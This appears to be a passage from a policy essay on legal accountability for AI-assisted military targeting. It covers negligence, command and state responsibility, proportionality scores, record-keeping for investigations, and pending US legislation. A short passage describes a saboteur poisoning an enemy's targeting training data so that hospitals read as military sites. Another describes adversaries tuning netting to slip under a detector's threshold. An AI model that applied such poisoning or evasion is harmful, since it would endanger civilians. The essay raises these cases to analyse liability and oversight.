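Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that human approval cannot amount to due care if the software delivers finished target profiles, because the person approving them never sees the context that gives the data meaning. Villar does not object to programs that only display what sensors have gathered. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, raise a similar concern about Israel's reported systems, which they believe already help to identify, select and nominate targets. The objection is strong if the analyst can see only "headquarters, 88%", but weaker if he has an hour to study the images behind the label, because he may then recognise the ambulances. Villar is right that approval proves little, but the analyst's ability to exercise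 judgement depends on how the army has designed the software and staffed the shift.

### Carelessness and war crimes

Failing to verify a target breaks IHL, but it isn't automatically a crime. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to attack a hospital intentionally. Massingham and McKenzie write in *Weapons reviews* that prosecutors must generally prove that the accused intended the prohibited result or knew that it was "virtually certain". Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is not enough. The colonel was negligent, which is less serious than recklessness, because she failed to notice a risk that a careful officer would have noticed. The treaty also excuses a factual mistake if it meant the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge, and does not expressly require the mistake to be reasonable.

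Crootof explains in *War torts* (2016) that war crimes must be "willful", which for certain violations includes recklessness. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied that standard to attacks on civilians but did not extend it to ordinary negligence. The outcome for the colonel therefore depends on what she believed when she approved the strike.

| What the colonel believed | Duty to verify | War crime at the ICC | War crime where recklessness counts |
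|---|---|---|---|
| It was a headquarters, and she had made every feasible check | Met | No | No |
| It was a headquarters, but she had skipped an easy check | Broken | No | No |
| It might well be a clinic, but she went ahead | Broken | Probably not | Probably |
| It was a working clinic with no soldiers in it | Broken | Yes | Yes |

An officer who makes an honest but careless mistake has not committed a crime under international law, though she may still be punished under national law. Many armies can try her for neglect of duty, and they can demote or dismiss her without a trial.

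Known error rates make the third row harder to apply. Suppose tests show that one in 20 of the software's "headquarters" labels is wrong, and the general orders strikes on 400 buildings with that label. A colonel who approves one of the strikes takes a 5% risk of a mistake, while the general can expect about 20 mistakes and be almost certain of at least one. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) reports an argument that knowledge exists where an army trains a system in one environment and uses it in another "where it predictably fails". That argument would cover a general who knew that the software labelled nearly every clinic a headquarters. If it also covered an error rate of one in 20, any general who fought a long air campaign using human reports of similar quality would be a criminal. No international court appears to have convicted anyone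 based on an average error rate.

The law can also give an officer a reason not to investigate a mistake. In *I Plead Ignorance* (2026), Jonathan Kwik models a user of autonomous weapons who learns that civilians died in an earlier incident and must decide whether to look into it. The colonel would face the same choice after the clinic strike. If she investigates and learns that the software confuses clinics with headquarters, approving the next such label without a check could put her in the third row. If she doesn't, she has a better chance of staying in the second, though the threat of a court martial for neglect would give her a reason to investigate. Kwik's formal model and illustrative scenarios establish the incentive to avoid investigating, but they don't measure how many officers act on it.

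### The general, the engineer and the state

Under the Rome Statute, a military superior can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish his subordinates' crimes only if he had effective control over them, knew or should have known that they were committing crimes or about to do so, and failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within his power. "Should have known" is a standard of negligence, so it seems to suit a general who set a quota and never asked how his staff met it. But the rule covers only subordinates' crimes. The colonel made an innocent mistake and committed no crime, so under this rule the general had nothing to prevent or punish.

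Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to adapt the rules on superiors and accomplices to such cases rather than adopt strict liability, which would punish people without proof of fault. Cho (2026), in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, proposes a presumption that shifts the burden of evidence to superiors, because opaque software makes fault hard to prove. This could help if the general had received several warnings about clinics and deleted them, but much less if nobody below him had committed a crime. The presumption would also have to fit with the Rome Statute's guarantee against reversing the burden of proof onto the accused.

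The engineer is even less likely to be convicted. Coco describes a "problem of many hands", in which programmers, companies, soldiers and politicians all contribute to an outcome and prosecutors struggle to single one out. Under the Rome Statute, a person is guilty of assisting a crime only if they acted in order to facilitate it, whereas the engineer wanted the model to work. A saboteur, however, may be guilty of a war crime. Coco imagines a cyber specialist who alters an enemy's training data so that its targeting system mistakes hospitals for military sites. The deceived army attacks in good faith, but the specialist intends the deaths. Most scholars reject convicting the software itself, since it has no intent and punishment would mean nothing to it.

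A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty of a crime. It is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, so if the colonel's headquarters failed to take feasible precautions, the state has broken IHL and owes reparation. The state may also have been able to know more than any one person did. The engineer knew that the training examples came from open country, the analyst knew that vehicles arrived at night, and a liaison officer down the corridor may have had the list of clinics. A criminal court cannot convict one person by combining what all three knew, but their combined knowledge is good evidence that the army could have discovered the truth. The American analyst's note about the school in Minab, which did not get through, is the same kind of evidence.

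Attributing a strike to a state is harder if an allied militia carried it out using the state's software. The humanitarian journal Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) describes two competing tests. The International Court of Justice applies the stricter test of effective control, meaning that the state directed or enforced the violations, while the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted overall control of the armed group. Opaque software makes effective control especially hard to prove. Enforcement is difficult under either test because families rarely find a court that will hear a claim against a foreign army, and governments often pay compensation without admitting fault.

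### When a person makes the same mistake

If a trusted informer, rather than software, had told the analyst that the building was a headquarters, the colonel would have had the same duty to verify the claim, and the same careless mistake would still not be a war crime.

People relied on a wrong map in the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people. In 2000 a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor found that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information. Nobody stood trial, but the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead.

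Software does change the evidence. Investigators can question an informer, who can be guilty himself if he lied, but they cannot question a model, and engineers may have replaced it since the strike. Coco expects the model's opacity to make it harder for prosecutors to establish what the accused knew. But a log might show that the colonel had the file open for nine seconds, and armies rarely keep such an exact record of how carefully an officer listened to an informer. If the army keeps the log, her carelessness may be easier to prove than it would have been in 1999.

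### The argument that no one is to blame

People blame each other morally for everyday carelessness that is not a crime. Some philosophers think learning machines can cause harm for which nobody deserves even moral blame. Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), argued that it is unfair to hold makers or operators responsible for a machine whose behaviour they cannot predict because it changes as it learns. Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), applied the problem to autonomous weapons and concluded that using them would be wrong, because fighting justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

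Applied to the clinic, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they could have known about it and had some control over it.
2. The analyst and the colonel could not see why the software's output was wrong.
3. The engineer could not have foreseen this error, because the model formed its own patterns from the training data.
4. Nobody can sensibly blame the software, and no one else had the necessary knowledge and control.
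5. Therefore no one is to blame for the deaths at the clinic.

The third premise has some technical support, since the ICRC warns that machine-learning systems can fail in ways that no one can anticipate through testing. But the engineer did not need to foresee the mistake at this particular clinic to be at fault. She knew that her examples came from open country, so she could have predicted that the model would make mistakes in towns and told the army.

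The second premise is weaker for a decision-support system than for an autonomous weapon, because a person still decides. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which security staff use software that flags an unarmed man as a threat. They watch the video, see that he has no weapon and leave him alone. They can discover that the software was wrong without knowing why. The colonel could have discovered the model's error from a public list, so her ignorance of its workings does not excuse her.

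The premise is stronger if nothing outside the software could have exposed the mistake. No single picture can show that a building is a headquarters in the way that video can show that a man is carrying a rifle. If the clinic had been new, unmarked and missing from every list, the colonel might have made every feasible check and still approved the strike. The ICRC is referring to this kind of case when it describes users who are willing but unable to scrutinise an output.

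### Blame for relying on the software

One reply is that people can be blamed for an earlier decision. A driver who knowingly sets off with worn brakes is to blame if she cannot stop at a crossing. Similarly, a colonel who knows that nobody has tested the model in towns is to blame for relying on it there, even if she cannot detect its error at the time. Wood and Rebera think that using an opaque system may be negligent if users can foresee that its unpredictability is likely to cause danger.

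This reply works only if relying on the software was unreasonable. Suppose the software is wrong one time in 20, the available informers are wrong one time in seven, and the colonel makes every feasible check. She has chosen the better source and done nothing wrong, yet 14 people are dead. Defenders of the responsibility gap find this disturbing because the army fired on purpose, so the deaths are unlike those in an earthquake. But a careful officer misled by a good scout is in the same position, so if there is a gap here, it has existed for as long as armies have acted on reports.

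Another reply is that several people can share responsibility. The analyst is at fault for accepting the label without opening the images, the colonel for not requiring a check of the list, the general for the quota, and the engineer for giving no warning about towns. Their shares do not have to add up to 100%, so the analyst's fault would be no smaller if the general's were greater. But each can honestly point to someone else who was supposed to catch the mistake. If the engineer was one of 200 and had reported the problem to a manager who ignored her, she may deserve very little blame.

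People also answer for the offices they hold. The general can be accountable for his headquarters although he has never heard of the clinic. He may have to explain the strike, apologise for it and resign, and he accepted that when he took command. This kind of accountability doesn't depend on blame, so the gap argument doesn't affect it. But it would be unjust to imprison him on the same basis. Crootof similarly argues that nobody should face criminal liability for what an autonomous weapon does unless someone acted intentionally or recklessly. She proposes "war torts" instead, under which the state would answer for serious violations. Holding the colonel accountable for her office is less fair, because her orders to approve 60 targets a day left her with little of the power that the office should carry.

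### What a score leaves out

Now suppose that the software was right about the headquarters, and that the clinic is next door. The software estimates that a strike would kill six people in the clinic. The colonel has to decide whether those deaths would be excessive compared with the military gain.

The 88% concerns only what the building is, so it does not settle that question. One headquarters might be directing shellfire at a crowded town, and another might belong to a brigade that is about to surrender. Both could score 88% and have an estimated six deaths from a strike, yet a reasonable commander might strike one and spare the other. Software could give each headquarters a value in points, but somebody would still have to decide how many points a patient's life is worth. If planners set that figure months earlier, they would have made the judgement without knowing about the surrender.

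Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, fears that decision-support systems will reduce this judgement to a calculation. One of her examples, which predates the present software, is the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" that American forces used. This was the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed approval from higher up. It did not determine whether a strike was lawful, but a colonel with a limit of ten may come to treat nine deaths as acceptable, even when the target is a single supply lorry and nine deaths would be excessive. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) extends the concern to other open-ended terms in the law of targeting, including those on distinction and precautions.

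An estimate can also leave out harm that nobody modelled. According to the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), the worst humanitarian effects of attacks on civilian infrastructure do not come from the initial strike. If the clinic has the district's only dialysis machines, some patients may die in the following weeks, and the estimate of six will not include them. The software then influences the decision by determining which harms the colonel considers.

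Leaving out a casualty estimate does not improve a decision, and it makes the decision harder to challenge. A colonel who expected six deaths has to explain why attacking the headquarters was worth them, while one who writes only "not excessive" does not. A colonel can use the estimate as evidence when she judges the strike, provided she knows what it omits.

Supporters of these systems argue that better information will help armies obey the law. The Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* quotes Ezekannagha, who expects "properly employed" systems to improve target validation and reduce uncertainty. An article on Israel's experience in the legal journal JUSTICE describes a similar benefit from letting commanders draw on more sources in real time. Dorsey herself accepts that such tools can sometimes help prevent violations.

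The clinic case is the best support for this claim. A program that compared every proposed target with lists of medical sites would have saved 14 lives and taken almost no time. Once an army has such a program, failing to use it could break the duty to take feasible precautions, so software can raise the legal standard as well as help people meet it. But the benefit depends on what the system finds. One that found ten times as many headquarters and no clinics would not help the colonel protect civilians. Ezekannagha is writing about counterfire (shooting back at enemy artillery), and a gun that has just fired is much easier to classify than a building with aerials. No army appears to have published a comparison of its compliance with and without these systems. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* warns that the promise of accuracy may be a "guise of protection" at a time when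 armies increasingly use IHL to justify destruction.

### Lawful strikes in large numbers

In "Military AI and the Specter of the Limitless War", Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that producing targets on a mass scale could make war far more destructive even if every label were correct and every strike lawful. The article appears in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026).

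IHL does not oblige anyone to attack a lawful target. Armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they cannot find and strike everything that the law allows. Decision-support systems weaken the last of these limits. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human team that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If an army struck them all and each strike killed two civilians on average, civilian deaths would rise from 200 to 36,500 a year. Every strike could still be proportionate, because commanders must weigh civilian harm against military gain for each attack separately, and the proportionality rule sets no limit on the total.

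Moral restraint also depends on somebody considering whether to hold back. Wood and Rebera point out that a system may correctly identify enemy fighters but miss the reasons for leaving them alone. A colonel who has heard that a brigade is about to surrender can decide to wait, but she is less likely to consider waiting on her fifty-ninth approval of the day. *Programmed to Obey*, by the lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), opposes autonomous weapons because of a related concern, even if the weapons follow the rules better than people do.

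The restraint argument has gaps. An army with a list of 18,250 targets still needs the aircraft and bombs to strike them. The military value of targets should also fall as an army works down its list, so that six expected deaths might be acceptable for the first headquarters and excessive for the hundredth. That would slow the campaign, but only if commanders reassess the value each time. Shereshevsky describes the argument as theoretical and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software. The figures from Somalia are consistent with the argument, but looser rules could also explain them.

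As one remedy, Shany and Shereshevsky explore a stricter proportionality rule for software-assisted strikes. The law could presume such a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. If the threshold were three deaths, the strike on the headquarters beside the clinic would be presumed illegal, and the colonel would have to justify it or call it off.

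Shereshevsky acknowledges that states would have to agree on what makes a target valuable, and that the rule could reward an enemy for hiding among civilians, since a brigade might put its headquarters over the threshold by moving four families into it. The rule has other problems. Nearly every strike would count as "assisted" if nearly every report passes through software, and if only some reports do, staff could escape the rule by typing a machine's label into a report of their own. An army might prefer an unreliable informer to an accurate detector because the informer's targets would face the looser rule. Commanders could also come to treat the threshold as an allowance, as they may have done with the cut-off value.

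A daily cap on how many targets a headquarters may approve would avoid some of this, because nobody would need to trace where each target came from. It would also give the analyst time to look up the clinic. But a commander whose troops were under attack would want to lift the cap, often with good reason.

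## Rules, records and investigations

A daily cap, like any other remedy, can be enforced only if someone can find out afterwards what the headquarters did. In March 2026 more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Hegseth about the Minab school. According to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), they asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified that the target was accurate. A truthful "yes" to the second question would reveal little, because a record of approval doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the target.

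*AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an opinion article, describes the Pentagon's response to reports that AI-enabled strikes had killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. The Pentagon said it was not possible to determine whether anyone had used AI. If that is right, an inquiry into how people had handled the machine's output could not begin.

### What an investigator would need

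To judge the strike on the clinic, an investigator would have to reconstruct what the analyst and the colonel had in front of them. That would take at least seven kinds of record.

| Record | What it would reveal about the clinic | Public evidence that a force keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Source data, with dates | Whether the images were recent and clear enough to show ambulances | Some: officials knew the age of the Minab imagery |
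| Model and version | Whether engineers had tested it in towns | None for targeting |
| Score and threshold | How far 88% was above the threshold, and who set it | None for individual strikes |
| What the reviewer opened | Whether the analyst saw the images or only the label | None |
| Time spent | Whether the review took four minutes or nine seconds | None: the 20 seconds in Gaza came from an officer's memory |
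| Contrary evidence | Whether anything on file pointed to a clinic, and who dismissed it | Some: the 2019 note on Minab survived, in a separate system |
| Reasons given | What convinced the colonel | Some: Claude reportedly drafted a legal justification for each Iranian target |

Forces may keep more records than they disclose, since software often logs who opened a file and when. But no force appears to have published a rule requiring staff to keep all seven records for every machine-assisted target, so outsiders don't know what they can ask for.

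An investigator needs the model version to repeat the analysis. With the original images and the same version, she could reproduce the 88% score, then mask the aerials on the clinic's roof and run the model again. If the score fell to 30%, the label had depended largely on the aerials. If engineers had since replaced the model and kept no copy, she would be testing a different program. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so staff would also have to save the text that the commander read and the request that produced it.

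The Minab strike shows why a record of contrary evidence is useful. In July, Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cited reporting that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. In the later account, staff expected Maven itself to raise the alarm. Both accounts may be true, but ignoring a warning is a different failure from trusting a system that gave none. A log of each warning and who dismissed it could show which happened.

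Even a complete file on one strike may not establish the analyst's state of mind. It may show that he had the images open for four minutes but not that he was on the telephone at the time. Records of many decisions are harder to misread. If one in 20 "headquarters" labels is wrong and the staff reject only two of 400 in a month, they have probably approved about 18 or more wrong ones. An auditor can work this out only if the staff keep the recommendations they rejected as well as those they approved.

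### What the American rules cover

The best-known American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Semi-autonomous weapons include some that find possible targets and point them out to an operator, so the directive can apply to a detector built into a weapon. But it excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it would not normally cover a program that labels drone video or ranks a list of buildings, even if an officer relied on it alone.

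The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, also apply to information tools and call for auditable methods and data sources. They don't specify what staff must save when someone approves a target.

In January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy for an "AI-first" force that prioritized speed. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning software that does not behave as people intend. He also ordered officials to put permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Directive 3000.09 remained in force, but a secretary can change it without a vote in Congress because it is a department policy.

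The contract terms led to a dispute with Anthropic, which wanted to rule out the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Just Security, the Pentagon rejected the company's proposed safeguards in February, designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but an appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's request for an emergency stay on 8 April. In a sworn declaration in June, a Pentagon official said that xAI's chatbot Grok had also contributed to Maven's work in the Iran war. A supplier can set limits on its own product, but the government can look for another supplier. Anthropic's two limits would not have prevented the strike on the clinic, because a colonel approved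 it.

### What Congress may add

A law would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used. The House version of the 2027 defence bill would require a revision of Directive 3000.09 to cover AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about using force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the uses named in the bill include target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said that many planners with different expertise check one another's work on a conventional plan, whereas the reasoning behind an AI system's plan is almost impossible to follow.

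The House text would clearly cover the software that labelled the clinic. The text calls for auditability and traceability, but the Pentagon would decide what they require. Staff might also argue that a detector did not "materially influence" a decision because an analyst wrote the final report. But without the detector, the analyst might never have looked at the building.

The Senate version covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. It requires that commanders be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", which includes being able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". This requirement suits a weapon better than an information tool. The software in the clinic case used no force, so the colonel had nothing to terminate. She could have cancelled the strike at any time but had no reason to. The Senate bill also requires training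 in how to question and override a system's output, which is more relevant to her case.

The Senate bill would also create a repository of AI failures. Just Security finds that most of the separate Senate proposals focus on technical faults, and few specifically require reports of civilian harm or overreliance on a system. Under a narrow definition of failure, the repository might not include Minab if Maven displayed an old record as designed.

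Senator Mark Kelly's bill comes closer to what an investigator needs, because it would require the Pentagon to retain records relating to targeting decisions. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require documentation and audits for high-consequence uses, and further human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require a named commander to be accountable for each attack or class of attacks. But the bills provide little guidance on which details staff must keep.

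Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban autonomous weapons from acting without appropriate human judgement. It includes a rare numerical test, under which the secretary could waive the ban only if, among other conditions, the system's error rate was no higher than that of trained people. The Senate's defence bill keeps the ban and drops the waiver, which makes the rule on weapons stricter. No comparable test applies to information tools such as Maven, which would have failed one on the 2024 figures.

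None of this appears to be law yet. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill on 10 June, while also urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. On 17 November, after the Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain. The two chambers of the outgoing Congress still had to agree on one text and pass it, and the main disagreements were over spending and Iran.

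The National Archives has already told federal agencies to keep AI usage and results as records if they rely on them to make decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. If military staff apply this guidance to targeting, they should keep the machine's label for the clinic, but they may not keep the threshold or a record of what the analyst opened.

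The Pentagon has more exact rules for programmers who use AI. Since 8 September, teams that use AI to write or test software have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use and treat AI-generated code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. No published American rule appears to require the same record for an AI-generated target.

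### "Appropriate" judgement elsewhere

British and NATO rules use similar language. The Cove quotes a 2024 British directive on AI that calls for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO principles that call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Both apply to military AI in general, so they cover information tools, which Directive 3000.09 does not. Australia's March 2026 policy requires lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls, but The Cove criticises it for not defining the standard for a commander who receives an AI recommendation.

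A critic named González told Responsible Statecraft that leaving "appropriate" undefined in Slotkin's bill creates a loophole that could make it meaningless. Another commentator, Klare, replied that the bill's exceptions are strict and would require a credible explanation from senior officials, though he conceded that a determined Pentagon will always find a way around Congress. There is a good reason to use a flexible word, since a crew facing an incoming missile can't deliberate like a planner who has a week. But an investigator can't tell whether the four minutes spent on the clinic were "appropriate" unless the army had already set a more definite standard for deliberate targets. Changing the adjective wouldn't solve this, because the "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons that 42 states called for in September 2025 also needs a definition.

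The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched and more than 50 states have endorsed, calls on states to train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits well enough to make context-informed judgements and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration includes decision-support systems, so this passage applies to both the analyst and the colonel. But it isn't legally binding, and there is little experimental evidence on whether training reduces automation bias. The declaration also calls for documentation that "relevant defense personnel" can audit, but it doesn't give courts or victims' families access.

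The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/58 led to informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. In its briefing for these exchanges, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until they had agreed on safeguards, including traceability and limits on speed based on what users can absorb. It also called for immediate transparency about AI's role in the use of force. The proposed moratorium would stop an army from striking the clinic because of the software's label but, read narrowly, it would still allow a program that only checked targets against medical lists. No binding agreement on decision-support systems appears to have followed by December 2026.

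### Who reads the records

Records are of little use unless someone has the time and authority to examine them. Since 2021 the Pentagon has built a system for preventing and responding to civilian harm. Its procedures are meant to help commanders understand where civilians are, assess reports of harm and apply the lessons to later operations. Just Security reports that resources for this work have fallen drastically since early 2025, although the policies still exist on paper. Centcom's team, for example, has shrunk from ten people to one.

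The Trump administration has sought to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine, but a defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*) that the administration needs Congress to repeal the law requiring the centre. Kelly's bill would protect another civilian-harm office at the Pentagon. Congress can keep such offices open without ensuring that they have enough staff. None of the Senate bills that Just Security examined covers how to investigate a strike in which an AI system contributed to civilian harm.

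The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that doesn't write legislation, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) on 16 September. The witnesses included Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Independent reviewers could test that warning with logs of how often staff reject recommendations and how long they take to decide. A command that investigates its own strike has an interest in the result, so it should not be the only body able to see those logs.

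### Would records slow an army down?

Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the US Air Force, supports oversight by Congress but worries that controls could constrain AI unnecessarily. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the hard part will be loosening restrictions promptly as the tools improve. In the magazine's other article, Deptula, a retired Air Force general, doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be much use in a war against a power such as China, where the pace and scale would be far greater. The Pentagon describes its civilian-harm plan as scalable to such a war, but nobody has tested it in one.

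Software can save the model version, score, threshold and files opened without taking any of the officer's time, but writing down reasons does take time. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 targets of American and Israeli forces in Iran over 40 days, an average of 425 a day. If someone spent two minutes writing a reason for each, that would take about 14 hours a day across both forces, or two people's working day. Checking the targets properly would take much longer, but the law already requires feasible checks whether or not anyone records them.

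A battery under fire may not have two minutes to write down its reasons. It could rely on the automatic log and write them afterwards, though there is then more risk that people will adjust them to fit the outcome. There is less excuse for delay in planned attacks, and Human Rights Watch argues that time pressure is no excuse when an army creates it by using AI. Commanders who want looser controls for a detector that has improved, as Bender does, will need records to prove the improvement.

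### Secrets and box-ticking

Publishing a full record could help the enemy. If the enemy learned that a detector ignored anything scoring below 50%, they could test different kinds of netting until their launchers scored below that. The files might also expose an informer or show how sharp a satellite's pictures are. These are good reasons not to publish them the day after a strike, but cleared inspectors, judges and members of Congress could still read them in private. Armies could publish summary figures, such as the number of recommendations staff rejected and the median review time. They could also lodge a digital fingerprint of each file with an outside body when the file is created. The fingerprint would not reveal the contents, but if anyone later changed the file, the two would no longer match.

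Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for the families of the dead, who need to know what happened to one particular building. An army could tell them that it had relied on an outdated record without revealing which satellite took the picture. If it refuses to say even that, the families have to trust the inspectors.

Officers may also fill in records mechanically. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* asks whether safeguards for national security AI will reduce harm or become a box-checking exercise, and points out that the Biden administration's rules gave agencies wide discretion to waive them. A tick beside "I have exercised independent judgement" is almost no evidence that the officer did so. A written explanation is little better if a language model produces it, because the model can justify striking a clinic as fluently as striking a headquarters.

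More specific questions are harder to answer without looking at the evidence. "Which evidence does not come from the software?" would have forced the analyst to name a source or admit that he had none. He could still invent an answer, but an investigator could check it. Software tests airport security staff more directly by inserting pictures of fictional weapons into their X-ray images to see whether they notice. A headquarters could similarly mix old cases with known mistakes into its analysts' work, on a training system that cannot pass targets to a weapon. It could then measure their judgement directly by comparing how often they approve the good and bad cases.

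Officers may be more cautious about what they write in records that lawyers could use against them. The American military faces a similar problem after aircraft accidents and often runs two inquiries. In the safety investigation, witnesses can speak under a promise that their statements won't be used to punish them, while a separate legal investigation gathers its own evidence. That arrangement might encourage an analyst to admit that he never opened the images. Holding only the confidential inquiry would be unacceptable when civilians have been killed.

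### Ninety seconds at 2:47 in the morning

The Cove describes an Australian commander who receives a target recommendation from an ally's model. The recommendation has a confidence score of 0.94, and the commander has never met the staff who spent 16 hours building the case for it. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, including 30 for the legal officer's advice, and has to invent a procedure because there is no standard one to follow. The article proposes five draft procedures for units to try, none of which is official Australian doctrine.

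- In a "call-and-response", the operator reads out the recommendation, its score, the model's identifier and where the data came from. The commander repeats each before authorising the strike.
- A "bias flag" marks targets when the training data is of unknown origin or came from a partner, or when engineers have recently updated the model. It doesn't stop the strike, but it changes what staff must document and can trigger a review.
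- A "second pair of eyes" must approve recommendations above a set risk to civilians, or any that come from a partner.
- The legal officer runs through five questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI" and whether Australia's own rules permit the strike.
- After the strike, the unit records the model, the score, the checks made and any flags, and sends this up for a wider review.

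The legal officer's first question is the most useful, because asking it would have exposed the weakness in the clinic case. But asking and answering five questions in 30 seconds leaves only six seconds for each. The unit would have to find the independent evidence before 0247, so the script works best as a list of what to prepare while the partner is still building the case.

Reading the score aloud is less valuable, because a commander who repeats "point nine four" still doesn't know how often the model is right in that terrain. The bias flag could also quickly lose its effect in a coalition where most recommendations come from partners, since people tend to ignore a warning that appears on nearly every target. The second approver should start from the original images, not the same screen.

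The proposed review covers only strikes, so it would miss recommendations that the commander refused. Including them would take little work and would show whether anyone in the unit ever rejects a recommendation. The Cove also calls on Australia to specify when a software update triggers a new legal review. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol requires states to review new weapons and methods of warfare, but lawyers disagree about whether it requires another review when engineers retrain a decision-support model. Without another review, a commander could receive a recommendation from a model that has changed since lawyers examined it.

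## How machine intelligence affects crises between states

A government that mobilises against a neighbour because of a false machine report may not get the chance to learn from its mistake, since the neighbour will probably respond before anyone has checked the log. In a war already under way, a review of one strike can still improve the procedure before the next. A machine report can cause a government to mobilise by mistake if it leaves leaders too little time to decide or wrongly convinces them that an opponent means to attack. Leaders may also be unsure whether an opponent used force deliberately or because of a software error. But an accurate report can prevent a war if it shows a frightened government that no attack is coming.

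Most of the evidence comes from surveys, exercises and theory. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) thinks it is too early for an empirical assessment, especially for nuclear forces. Conventional crises provide little more evidence.

### How long leaders have

Software can give leaders more time or less, depending on what it speeds up:

time to decide = time until the attack − time to detect and report it − time needed to respond

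In an invented example, a neighbour needs 72 hours to attack after its first visible movement. Intelligence staff take 30 hours to detect and report the movement, and the army needs 24 hours to man its defences, so the government has 18 hours to decide. If software cuts detection and reporting to six hours, the government has 42 hours. But if the neighbour also buys planning software and can now attack after 36 hours, the government has only six. If the army could man its defences in 12 hours instead of 24, the government would again have 18 hours, and less reason to mobilise as a precaution.

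Horowitz writes that armies want to attack faster because commanders hope to act at "machine speed", before an opponent can respond. Their opponents may then fear losing a conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision. People under time pressure tend to rely on quick intuition instead of deliberation. An article in War on the Rocks lists shorter decision times among the sources of unintended escalation, along with disinformation and vulnerable networks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says that China's army wants AI so that it can act faster than its adversaries, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

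Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that armies will let this happen. Leaders dislike limiting their own options in a crisis, and armed forces want equipment that works. Much depends on the advantage of striking first. If an army gains little by attacking two days earlier, its government can use the time gained from a faster warning to check the report. If a first strike would destroy half the enemy's aircraft on the ground, the government may only use that warning to attack sooner.

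An exercise by the Carnegie Endowment suggests that AI could also slow leaders down. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, gave technology and regional experts an invented crisis in which China blockaded Taiwan. The group had a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended what it did. They treated it as "just another voice in the process" and did not trust it automatically, weighing its advice against that of the people around the table.

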